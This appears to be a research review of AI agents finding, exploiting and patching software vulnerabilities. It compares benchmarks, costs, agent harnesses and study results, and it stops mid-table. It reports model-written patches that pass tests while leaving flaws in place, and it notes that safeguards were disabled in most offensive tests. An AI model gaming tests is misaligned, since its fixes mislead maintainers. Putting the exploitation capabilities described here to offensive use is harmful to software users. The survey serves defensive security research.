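An agent that can explain a crash may still need help exploiting it. For one of the Linux flaws that Bajaj and colleagues found, their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, worked out the cause of the crash in several hours without help. When the researchers then tried to build an exploit, they gave the agent a collection of known techniques and guided it through the harder parts.

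One of the kernel's defenses stopped the agent's program as soon as it triggered the flaw. The agent tried for two days to get around this defense, without success. A human expert then studied the code and found a solution that involved an unrelated part of the kernel. With this solution and some further advice, the agent completed the exploit, which earned $10,000 in a Google reward program. The researchers also patched the flaw.

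According to the researchers, the agent often had to try a known technique and get an error before it discovered that the technique didn't fit, while an expert could rule it out in advance. They conclude that exploiting complex flaws in a well-defended Linux kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports similar impressions from people who were testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialized models in May.

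Other evidence from the same period suggests the opposite. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a V8 flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Its exploit followed a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had once discussed with another expert and that the two had dismissed as too complex.

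The stalled agent is a single case, and Opus 4.6 almost never built exploits by itself in Anthropic's tests, so the case is weak evidence that current models would need the same help. It is still good evidence that an agent can explain a flaw long before it can exploit it.

### Which limits still hold

Several limits that researchers reported in the spring have weakened. At that time, most models could not escape V8's sandbox. By September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had completed an exploit in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs (54%) with V8's defenses on. In half of those runs, the harness prompted the model to keep trying.

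Opus 4.6's poor results on Windows are also weak evidence of how stronger models would perform. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos worked from flaws that vendors had already patched. It crashed Windows with 18 of 21 kernel flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. It also built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches.

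It has also become less certain that critical steps need an expert. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as able to build exploits without step-by-step guidance, which contradicts the need for an expert as a general rule. Long attacks also succeeded without an expert's help in the British AI Security Institute's network tests, although these did not include exploits for a hardened kernel.

The gap between causing a crash and gaining control has lasted longer, as Mythos 5.1's results on the severity ladder show. Better models may narrow it, but they can't close it completely if some of the flaws can't be exploited.

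Well-configured defenses may still stop many attacks. In Anthropic's account of outside testing in April, Mythos Preview found no new exploit in a fully patched and properly configured sandbox. The leading models have become much better at exploitation since then, so that result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

Most of these results also come from models with their cyber safeguards disabled. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safeguards back on for GPT-5.5, the safeguards blocked the agent before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it made no progress toward an exploit. Anthropic applies strong safeguards to Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of its newest model. Organizations must apply to use Mythos 5.2 for security work.

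## Whether agents do better with prescribed phases

A developer can build the phases into the harness, with one step to map the project, another to look for flaws and another to check them. Ordinary program code passes the results between steps. Alternatively, the developer can give a strong model a short request and let it decide what to do next. Carlini and colleagues did this with Mythos Preview, using a one-paragraph prompt that asked it to find a vulnerability.

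A fixed sequence lets steps that use little compute discard most of the code before more compute-intensive steps begin, and each agent's context window holds only what its own step needs. But agents in later steps never examine the discarded code, whereas an agent that works freely can go back to code it has set aside.

Few real systems rely entirely on prescribed phases or leave the agent entirely free to choose its own order. For its searches with the one-paragraph request, Anthropic also ranked the files beforehand and had another agent review the reports, so the searching agent chose its own order only between those two steps.

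### Making the agent test its suspicions

Bajaj and colleagues claim that agents work best in a structured workflow with several steps, and less well when simply asked to find vulnerabilities. They base this on their own searches, not on a controlled experiment.

Their clearest case is device firmware. When the researchers asked an agent directly for vulnerabilities, it produced guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong. It did better when it first identified the open-source projects the firmware had borrowed from, looked for flaws in those, and then had to validate each one. The agent once reported an encryption flaw because some Bluetooth code used blank keys. When a researcher asked it to validate the finding, it examined captured Bluetooth traffic, found the device never ran that code, and corrected its report.

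The order of the steps also seemed to matter with Windows drivers. The researchers had the agent describe what a driver does and suggest possible flaws before examining the implementation. Otherwise it tended to fixate on patterns common in decompiled code (code that a tool reconstructs from a finished program) and sometimes ignored the driver's purpose.

A verification step did not eliminate false positives. Agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and ran a proof of concept for each on a local copy. A further review by agents removed half of the reports, but people still found many false positives among the rest, such as flaws that were exploitable only in the test setup.

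Simply asking for vulnerabilities is also a weak baseline. A current agent with a short prompt often builds the program and tests suspected flaws without being told to. The firmware case is therefore better evidence for testing than for a fixed order of phases. The driver case does concern order, but the researchers report only an impression.

### The AIxCC systems of 2025

In the AIxCC final, seven teams' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organizers had written by hand and modeled on past vulnerabilities. The organizers also supplied fuzzing entry points, so a system could check any input by running it.

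All seven systems divided the work among separate components, but the teams disagreed about how much of it to leave to language models:

| Team | Approach |
|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Several independent bug finders that shared test inputs, plus eight agents for repairs |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows of small subtasks, with mid-tier models only where older tools fell short |
| Theori | Agents at most stages, organized around a list of suspected bugs |
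| Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate strategies for using models, with very little fuzzing |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing and program analysis, with models in supporting roles |

Team Atlanta won the AIxCC finals with a system called Atlantis. The team added any technique that found something its other techniques missed, so it did not have to decide whether models or older tools were better. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that Fuzzing Brain relied most heavily on models, producing about 90% of its triggering inputs through their direct reasoning. It ran thousands of agents in parallel to make up for their unreliability.

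Theori, which came third, strongly favored agents but still used a fixed sequence. Theori (2025) explains that the codebases were too large for agents to scan, so the system gave models pieces of code and asked them to list possible bugs in a single response. It also ran Infer, a conventional analysis tool whose reports were wrong about 99.9% of the time in this setup. Together, these steps could produce tens of thousands of suspected bugs.

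To reduce that number, a model first estimated how likely each report was to be real, for about $0.001 per report. An agent then investigated the top 20%, for about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost $10 and the investigations $1,000, compared with $5,000 to investigate them all. For each report that survived, another agent tried to trigger the bug while a third wrote a repair.

To check a recent change, Theori used a simpler design in which an agent received the change and looked for bugs in it. The agent produced far fewer false positives. Theori therefore chose between a pipeline and a freer agent based on how much code there was to search.

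Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) first advises breaking the task into parts. But every part needs software to schedule it, build the target and move data. Theori reports that the main failures it had to fix came from this supporting software, not from the overall approach.

The contest provides little evidence about whether prescribed phases help. The teams used different models, tools and amounts of engineering, and any of these could have led to a higher rank. The models are also old now. Theori used Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 to write triggering inputs, and its view that agents could not scan a whole codebase reflected what such models could do at an acceptable cost.

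### Filtering a codebase in six stages

*OpenAnt* takes the idea of low-compute filters further by using no language model in its first two stages. The table shows how many functions remained after each stage, across eight open-source projects and in OpenSSL alone.

| Stage | What happens | Eight projects | OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parsing | Conventional software extracts every function and records which functions call which | 64,132 | 15,232 |
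| 2. Reachability | The software keeps functions that outside input appears able to reach | 2,281 | 390 |
| 3. Exposure | An agent explores the surrounding code and keeps functions it considers exploitable | 586 | 49 |
| 4. Detection | A model looks for a vulnerability in each function | 376 | 28 |
| 5. Simulated attack | A model tries to work out a realistic attack | 190 | 3 |
| 6. Dynamic testing | A model writes a test and runs it in an isolated container | 144 | 1 |

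The evaluation cost $1,461, almost three-quarters of which went to the third stage, in which an agent explores the code. Sending all 64,132 functions through that stage would have cost about $23,700, so the reachability filter saved a great deal of money. But a free-running agent wouldn't examine every function either, so a fairer comparison would be with an agent that could spend the same $1,461 as it saw fit. The developers did not run that comparison.

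They also did not measure how many real flaws the filters discarded. The reachability filter finds entry points partly by web framework conventions, then follows calls from them. It removed 97% of the functions in OpenSSL, which is a library rather than a web application. Some of those functions may be reachable in ways the filter can't detect.

Two workflow automation tools, Flowise and n8n, account for 113 of the 144 reproduced findings, while OpenSSL and the web framework Rails account for one each. Because a model wrote both the test and the environment it ran in, some of the 144 could come from faulty tests, like the supposed leak in wolfSSL.

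A fixed pipeline built on Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now old models, found and reproduced flaws at moderate cost. The study didn't compare it with an agent that had no prescribed phases, so it is unclear whether the pipeline was the reason for these results.

### Letting the model find its own way

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities without specialized tools, a custom harness or special prompts. It sometimes looked at past fixes and searched for similar bugs that remained, which a developer might otherwise have built in as a separate step.

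In December 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic test that compared four ways to find logic bugs. A logic bug breaks a rule called an invariant.

- In agentic code review, an agent reads the code and looks for violations.
- In informal correctness proofs, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules. A gap in the argument points to a possible bug.
- In model-assisted fuzzing, the model helps a fuzzer search for a violation.
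- In model-driven symbolic execution, the model directs a tool that treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead to a given result.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes a test set of 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The model received the code as it was before each bug was fixed and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. An input succeeded if the fixed and unfixed versions of the program responded to it differently.

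The researchers ran each method three times per bug with Claude Mythos 5, and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded. In the blind version the model had to infer the invariant from the code, and in the informed version the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Found blind, out of 21 | Found when informed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
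| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

The two methods that relied mainly on the model's own reasoning did far better than the two that relied on another tool. The difference between code review and informal proofs is too small to rank them, and it reversed when the researchers supplied the invariant. In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the model identified 13 bugs by reading the code but the tool confirmed only two, so the tool limited the results more than the model did.

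Knowing the invariant also mattered more than the choice between the two best methods. Knowing it raised code review from 11 to 20 and informal proofs from 8 to 21. This suggests the hardest part was working out what the program was supposed to do.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about prescribed phases, because an informal proof also prescribes a way of working and none of the four methods was a pipeline with separate agents for mapping, analysis and checking. The result is evidence against the assumption that adding a conventional tool will make a strong model better at finding flaws.

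*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports success with a fixed sequence of phases that includes fuzzing. In its Code-Augur system, a model first infers invariants and writes them into the program as checks. A fuzzer then tries to violate these checks, favoring inputs that come close. Any violation leads to further review. On two benchmarks, drawn from AIxCC and a public vulnerability database, the system found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other agent systems, including Atlantis.

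The contrast with Anthropic's result could come from how the fuzzer used the invariants. An ordinary fuzzer looks for a crash, which a logic bug may never cause. Code-Augur turns the invariants into checks, so the fuzzer can detect a violation and gradually work toward one. The test sets also differed, since AIxCC supplied fuzzing entry points and included many memory errors, while Anthropic chose only logic bugs. Fuzzing after a model has inferred the invariants may therefore work well only when the harness can turn them into checks.

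### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

New security systems often come with new models, which makes it hard to tell which of the two improved the results. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tried to separate the two effects by testing coding agents with no security-specific additions. The agents attempted 104 web puzzles from the security company XBOW. For each puzzle, they received the address of a running application, but not its source code, and had to recover a flag.

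The researchers first ran three agents twice each with GPT-5, with a limit of $0.75 per puzzle. Codex solved 70 puzzles in each run, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. They then compared Codex with the published scores of two specialized systems that used the same or nearly the same models. MAPTA divides the work among three roles, one of which validates findings. PentestGPT V2 estimates how difficult a task is, keeps a memory and searches through a tree of possible attacks.

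| Model | Codex, average of two passes | Codex, solved in either pass | Specialized system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | MAPTA: 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | PentestGPT V2: 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | No matching result |

With the model held roughly constant, the specialized systems led plain Codex by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points, but two passes of Codex overtook both. Two passes with GPT-5 cost about $55, while MAPTA reported $21 for the whole set. With that model, the specialized system would have been the better choice for a buyer with a fixed budget.

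Changing the model made a bigger difference. Plain Codex gained 25 percentage points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The newer model also had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 of the 104 puzzles for $0.75 or less each.

Dhakal and colleagues also tried adding security instructions to Codex with GPT-5. Without them, it solved 70 puzzles in each of two passes. It solved 64 and 58 with a detailed prompt, and 60 and 68 with a broader one. Both prompts also raised the cost. Part of the drop could be chance, because 22 puzzles changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse between two identical passes, but the results provide no evidence that telling the agent how to work helped.

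The researchers did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2, and about 40 of the puzzles needed repairs before they would run. Some of the measured lead could therefore come from differences in test conditions. The rest could come from memory, validation or better decisions about when to give up, so even a real lead wouldn't show that a fixed order of phases helps.

*Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter comparison, this time on source code. The researchers kept the model and the harness the same and changed only the playbook, a set of files with instructions for how the agent should search. The playbook started empty. An agent searched projects with known vulnerabilities, an evaluator scored its findings, and a third agent revised the playbook to address the failures. The system then ran the old and new versions on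 the same projects and kept the better one. After the system had worked through 813 vulnerabilities published from 2023 to 2025, the researchers froze the playbooks and tested them on 371 from the first four months of 2026.

GPT-5.4 in Codex and GLM-5.1 in OpenCode each developed a playbook. The researchers then gave the playbooks to two smaller Qwen models in OpenCode, with a short supplement adapted to each model. The table shows how many of the 371 target flaws each agent found.

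| Model | No playbook | GPT-5.4's playbook | GLM-5.1's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 23 | Not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | Not tested | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 7 | 17 |

Every agent found more target flaws with a playbook, but the gains varied widely. GPT-5.4 found almost four times as many and demonstrated the full security impact of all 23. GLM-5.1's increase from 36 to 42 is small enough to be chance. The smaller models benefited more from GLM-5.1's playbook, which favors broad coverage and leaves fewer decisions to the agent than GPT-5.4's does.

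The absolute numbers are low partly because an agent got no credit for finding a different real vulnerability in the same project. GPT-5.4 was the only judge, although people checked its decisions for consistency and examined a sample of findings more closely.

However, in roughly 2% to 7% of cases, the agent found the target flaw without a playbook but missed it with one. If those percentages refer to all 371 cases, 7% is about 26 flaws, and only GLM-5.1 found that many without a playbook. It would then have missed most of its original 36 finds when using a playbook and found others instead. The researchers suspect that a playbook directs attention away from flaws that a less focused search would find. The misses could also be due to chance.

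The study also doesn't isolate the effect of prescribed phases. More than 80% of the text in both playbooks is about types of vulnerability, and the rest describes the workflow. Nearly every revision changed both, so the experiment can't show whether the agents benefited from a better procedure or better information.

### How far the results conflict

Written instructions helped in the playbook study and seemed to hurt on the web puzzles. The difference may arise largely because an agent solving a puzzle knows it has succeeded when it finds the flag, while an agent searching source code has to decide for itself whether a finding is real and serious. GPT-5.4's playbook helped most with that decision. The share of its findings that the judge accepted as serious rose from 10.7% to 27.1%. In a sample of accepted findings that did not match the target, the share that people judged false fell from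 5 of 17 to 0 of 25. GLM-5.1's playbook allowed weaker evidence, and its rate of false findings stayed at about 44%.

Another difference is that Wang, Ng and colleagues kept only revisions to their instructions that did at least as well in a direct comparison, while Dhakal and colleagues tested two prompts that had not been selected this way. Codex also solved two-thirds of the puzzles without help, which left less room for improvement than in the source-code searches.

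Stronger models probably need less structure, but the evidence for this is mixed. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's blind test of code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 logic bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Better models clearly improved the simple method, but Anthropic did not test whether they would also improve a more structured one. In the playbook study, GPT-5.4 had the largest gain in the number of flaws found, ahead of both small models. Poor performance without guidance predicted an agent's gain better than model size did.

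The case for structure is stronger when money is limited. On the web puzzles, plain Codex with GPT-5 spent an average of $0.15 on each success and $0.51 on each failure. With GPT-5.5, it spent $0.44 and $3.47. A harness that stopped hopeless attempts early could save most of the money spent on failures, even if it solved no additional puzzles. Theori's scoring step and OpenAnt's filters save money similarly, by keeping expensive agents away from unpromising code.

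Whether prescribed phases help depends partly on the type of flaw, because each filter relies on an assumption about what a flaw looks like. *OpenAnt* is designed for flaws in which outside input reaches a dangerous operation. Its scope excludes many others, such as missing resource limits and errors in how several parts of a program interact. An agent that reviews code freely can look for these, but it may miss a more ordinary flaw that a systematic check of every entry point would have caught.

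These studies therefore support required tests and inexpensive filters more strongly than a fixed order of phases. To test order directly, researchers could run the same model with the same tools, information and budget, and vary only whether the harness or the model chooses the next step. Repeating the test with a weak and a strong model, on both memory errors and logic bugs, would also show whether the answer changes as models improve.

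## How success depends on the phase, the budget and the starting information

An agent that fails to repair a flaw may never have found it, or may have run out of money just before finishing. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. CyberGym-E2E, an end-to-end benchmark by Shi and colleagues, checks each run at several points to show more clearly where agents fail.

### Four checks on each run

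CyberGym-E2E contains 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. They come from the OSS-Fuzz archive, which includes an input that triggers each flaw. Shi and colleagues located the change that fixed each flaw. They dropped about half the original candidates because the developers' note on the change was uninformative or seemed to cover unrelated problems. They also dropped flaws they couldn't reproduce and projects whose tests they couldn't get to run properly. The benchmark therefore favors well-documented flaws in well-tested projects. It began with 615 tasks, and some results cover only those.

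Each run goes through four checks in order:

1. The agent's input makes the original program crash.
2. The agent's repair stops that crash.
3. The project's own tests still pass.
4. The repair also stops the crash caused by the input in the archive.

An agent completes the task by passing the first three checks. The last check only shows whether the agent repaired the flaw the researchers had in mind.

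A run counts as passing a check only if it passed all the earlier ones. Dividing each pass rate by the previous one therefore gives the success rate among the runs that reached that check. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 triggered a crash in 24.9% of tasks and both triggered and stopped one in 21.9% of tasks, so it passed the second check in 21.9 ÷ 24.9 = 88.0% of the runs that reached it.

| Check | Opus 4.5, all runs | Opus 4.5, runs that reached the check | GPT-5.4, all runs | GPT-5.4, runs that reached the check |
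|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input triggers a crash | 24.9% | 24.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Repair stops that crash | 21.9% | 88.0% | 66.2% | 97.5% |
| Project's tests pass | 19.2% | 87.7% | 65.9% | 99.5% |
| Repair stops the archived crash | 7.6% | 39.6% | 22.2% | 33.7% |

Both models had $10 and 90 minutes per task. Opus 4.5 attempted the original 615 tasks and GPT-5.4 attempted all 920, so the comparison is approximate. Newer models have since replaced both, so the table mainly shows where agents failed at the time.

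In nearly all the failed tasks, the agent never triggered a crash. GPT-5.4 failed 34.1% of the tasks, including 32.1% in which it never triggered a crash. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 80.8% and 75.1%. Once GPT-5.4 triggered a crash, it almost always produced a repair that passed the tests.

The large drop at the last check is mostly due to the agent finding a different flaw, since it can't know which one the researchers chose. GPT-5.4 completed about 606 tasks but stopped the archived crash in only about 204. A few of the other 400 or so may have been poor repairs of the intended flaw. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of repairs only added a check at the line where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in place. Such a repair could prevent the crash caused by the agent's own input but not the archived one.

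GPT-5.4 could therefore find and repair some flaw in about two-thirds of the tasks, but the intended one in less than a quarter. The lower figure probably understates its ability, because the task asked for only one flaw and the agent could stop after finding a different one. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many flaws as they can, but did not test this.

### What the patch-only results leave out

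Agents do much better in the patch-only version than in the end-to-end tasks:

| Model | Patch-only | End-to-end | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 63.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 21.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that discovering the flaw is the main bottleneck, but the difference between the end-to-end and patch-only results also reflects the difficulty of writing a proof of concept. The patch-only version gives the agent a crash report showing where the program failed and an archived input, so it doesn't have to write one. In the end-to-end task, an agent that recognizes the faulty line still fails if it can't build a valid file to reach it.

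It isn't an exact measure of the two together, either. GPT-5.4 repaired 97% of the flaws for which it had triggered a crash by itself, but only 87% of the flaws in the patch-only version. The flaws it could find were probably easier to repair, and it had already studied the code.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates discovery from the proof of concept by describing each flaw to the agent but withholding the input that triggers it. In the original benchmark, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 141 of 1,507 flaws, or 9.4%. Writing the input was a serious obstacle for a model of that generation, even when it had a description of the flaw.

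This was less true of later models. Epoch AI lists a CyberGym score of 74% for Opus 4.6. On the end-to-end tasks, it stopped the archived crash only 26.2% of the time, even without a spending limit. The benchmarks use different tasks, and the end-to-end tasks also require a repair, but repairs account for little of the difference. Opus 4.6 probably had more trouble finding a particular flaw than triggering one it knew about.

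An older benchmark, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), shows a similar gap between repairing and exploiting flaws when agents are given a specific flaw and don't have to find it. It used 40 flaws for which software projects had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. OpenAI's Codex repaired 90% and exploited 32.5%, while Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The researchers' own agents were more balanced, repairing 45% to 60% and exploiting 40% to 67.5%, so repair was not easier for every agent.

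High repair scores may also overstate success, because a repair can pass the available tests without fixing the whole problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior, and both models had a low success rate. The researchers chose difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so ordinary repairs should go better. Still, they found repairs that added code to pass the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place, a weakness that a crash-based check is likely to miss.

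Vals AI, which evaluates models, applies a stricter check for this or a similar reason. The repaired program must also behave like the developers' fixed version on hidden inputs.

### Three ways to fail

Shi and colleagues read failed runs of Opus 4.5 and found three types of failure. They did not assign these types to phases, so the phases in the last column are an interpretation.

| Type | What goes wrong | Phase |
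|---|---|---|
| Analysis failure | The agent finds the vulnerable region but can't trace the path from the input to the error, or lacks specialized knowledge | Targeted code search and forming a hypothesis |
| Resource exhaustion | Large files and long outputs fill the context window, or the agent gives up after a few failed hypotheses | Reconnaissance and search when the window fills up; verification when the agent gives up |
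| Ineffective exploration | The agent tries arbitrary inputs and makes little use of the results | Verification |

Ineffective exploration means poor testing and, despite its name, has little to do with the first look at a project. It often follows an analysis failure, so a single run can include both.

All three can end a run before the first crash, which fits the low pass rate at the first check. Shi and colleagues don't report how common each type was, so it's unclear which improvement would help most. They suggest specialized tools for difficult subjects such as cryptography, and more selective reading to save space in the context window.

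### More time and more money

The spending limit had a large effect on some models, but not all. The table shows how many of the original end-to-end tasks each model completed. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code, and the other models ran in their own companies' harnesses.

| Model | $1 per task | $2 per task | $5 per task | $10 per task | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
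| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | Not tested |

Raising the spending limit above $5 barely improved Sonnet 4.5's results. Opus 4.5 cost much more per token, and over half of its runs reached the $10 limit before finishing. Without the limit, it had the best result in the table, but the other models were not run without one.

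Shi and colleagues also describe diminishing returns from extra time. This is clear for Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 12.5% of tasks in 30 minutes, 20.8% in 60 and 22.6% in 90. But Opus 4.5, without a spending limit, went from 13.9% to 23.2% to 34.1% over the same periods, gaining slightly more in the last half hour than in the one before. Ninety minutes was too short to show where its progress would level off.

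Removing the $10 limit raised Opus 4.6's completion rate from 37.9% to 62.6%, close to GPT-5.4's result with the limit in place. The extra money helped the agent find and trigger flaws but made little difference to its repairs. The agent triggered a crash in 66.3% of tasks, up from 39.7%, while the share of runs with a crash that went on to complete the task hardly changed, from 95.5% to 94.4%.

A higher limit also changes the cost of each success. Dividing the limit by the success rate gives the maximum average cost per completed task, including failed runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, this maximum was about $17 with the $2 limit and $44 with the $10 limit. For Opus 4.5, it was $100 with the $2 limit, $45 with the $5 limit and $52 with the $10 limit. A low limit was therefore economical for Gemini 3 Pro but not for Opus 4.5. It also left more of the difficult flaws unfound.

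Another way to increase the budget for a task is to let the model reason for longer. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, Wang, Shi and colleagues raised GPT-5's success rate from 7.7% to 22.0% by changing its reasoning effort from minimal to high. The same change helped Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly.

### Whether feedback makes a second attempt better

A second attempt with feedback raised Opus 4.5's completion rate from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. Opus 4.5 therefore completed about 11% of the tasks it had failed the first time, and Sonnet 4.5 about 5%.

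Some of these second attempts might have succeeded without feedback. Shi and colleagues write that failed tasks "overwhelmingly fail again" without guidance, but they give no figure for retrying the same tasks that way, which is needed to measure how much the feedback helped. Even with feedback, 89% of Opus 4.5's failed tasks failed again, so "overwhelmingly fail again" could describe retries with or without it.

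*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a retry helps without feedback. It tested five agents on 13 Android apps under several conditions, 250 combinations in all, and ran each combination twice with no feedback between attempts. The first attempt succeeded in 63 cases, and the second succeeded in 14 of the remaining 187, or 7.5%. The retry raised the overall success rate from 25.2% to 30.8%, a gain of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 7.1 and 4.8 points in the feedback experiment.

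The Android tasks are too different from CyberGym-E2E to serve as a control, and a few of the second successes may have come from changes in the test setup or from a model refusing the first time. But an unaided retry can evidently produce a gain of about this size, so the published results don't establish that the feedback helped, though it may have.

Repeating a search with the same agent also tends to find the same flaw. In the Android tests, both attempts succeeded in 47 cases. The researchers could compare the two flaws in 44 of these cases, and the flaws were the same in 42. This is a good reason to give each agent a different file, as Anthropic did, or to use different models. In the original CyberGym tests, the best model without extended reasoning solved 17.9% of tasks, while all the models together solved 27.2%. Some of that gain came from having more attempts.

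### The price of a lucky run

If a search takes many attempts, the cost of the successful one is a poor measure of the cost of finding a flaw. In Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD, the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000.

The average run therefore cost about $20, and someone with $50 could afford two or three. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, three runs have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. The expected cost is:

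cost per run ÷ chance of success per run = $20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000

If runs are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Those thousand runs would cost about $20,000. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 runs and $60,000.

These figures are only illustrative, because a single success gives a poor estimate of a probability. The runs also differed because each agent concentrated on a different file. If success depended mostly on being assigned the right file, another agent with the same file could have a much better chance than one in a thousand.

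The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other, less serious findings. If there were about 40, the average cost was around $500 each. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. In both cases the total cost is more useful for planning a search than the cost of the best run.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a series of agents that found flaws in the Linux kernel, confirmed them and wrote repairs. One pass with the company's specialized model used $1.2 million in model usage and found 948 flaws that would let a user with limited rights take control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the average cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built a working exploit for each one. These results go far beyond the kernel results from earlier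 in the year. The average cost includes model usage on failed attempts, but not the work of the engineers who built the system or the maintainers who have to review the repairs.

The average also depends on how many flaws are left to find. The data-transfer tool curl is much smaller than the Linux kernel, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined it. According to Epoch AI, the model found one minor flaw in curl and reported four that weren't real.

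For the same reason, a rise in the number of flaws found doesn't show how much better a new model is. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview was released. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

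### What the agent knows at the start

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, each of which adds to the information in the one before:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the repair |
| 1 | A written description of the flaw |
| 2 | The sequence of function calls that led to the crash |
| 3 | The developers' repair and the repaired code |

GPT-4.1 with OpenHands reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Wang, Shi and colleagues report that the information at levels 2 and 3 raised its success rate much further.

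The 3.5% understates how often the agent found a flaw at level 0. To count as a success, an input had to crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one, so the agent got no credit for finding a different flaw that the repair left in place. CyberGym-E2E gives credit for such finds, which is one reason its completion rates are much higher.

Those CyberGym results are from 2025 and are now out of date. The best score at launch was about 20%. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%. These are level 1 scores, so they show that agents have become very good at reproducing a flaw that has been described to them, but they are much weaker evidence of how well agents search for flaws.

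Small differences between the top scores mean little. The security company depthfirst found that some apparent failures came from faults in the benchmark, such as a description that didn't match the repair. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The leaderboard on the *CyberGym* website also counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so an agent with ten attempts per task has an advantage over the same agent with one.

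Agents may also start with or without the source code. In the Android tests, they received either the finished app alone, with its code scrambled to make it hard to read, or the same app plus its source code. They had two hours to build an attack, acting either as another app on the victim's phone or as a remote user with an ordinary account.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote 495 checks, called probes, to score the attacks. Most of them test rules specific to one app. For example, the home-automation app Home Assistant can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to change the phone's recorded location. One probe checks whether that location has changed. A flaw that lets another app change it causes no crash, and a sanitizer would miss it.

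| | Finished app only | With source code |
|---|---|---|
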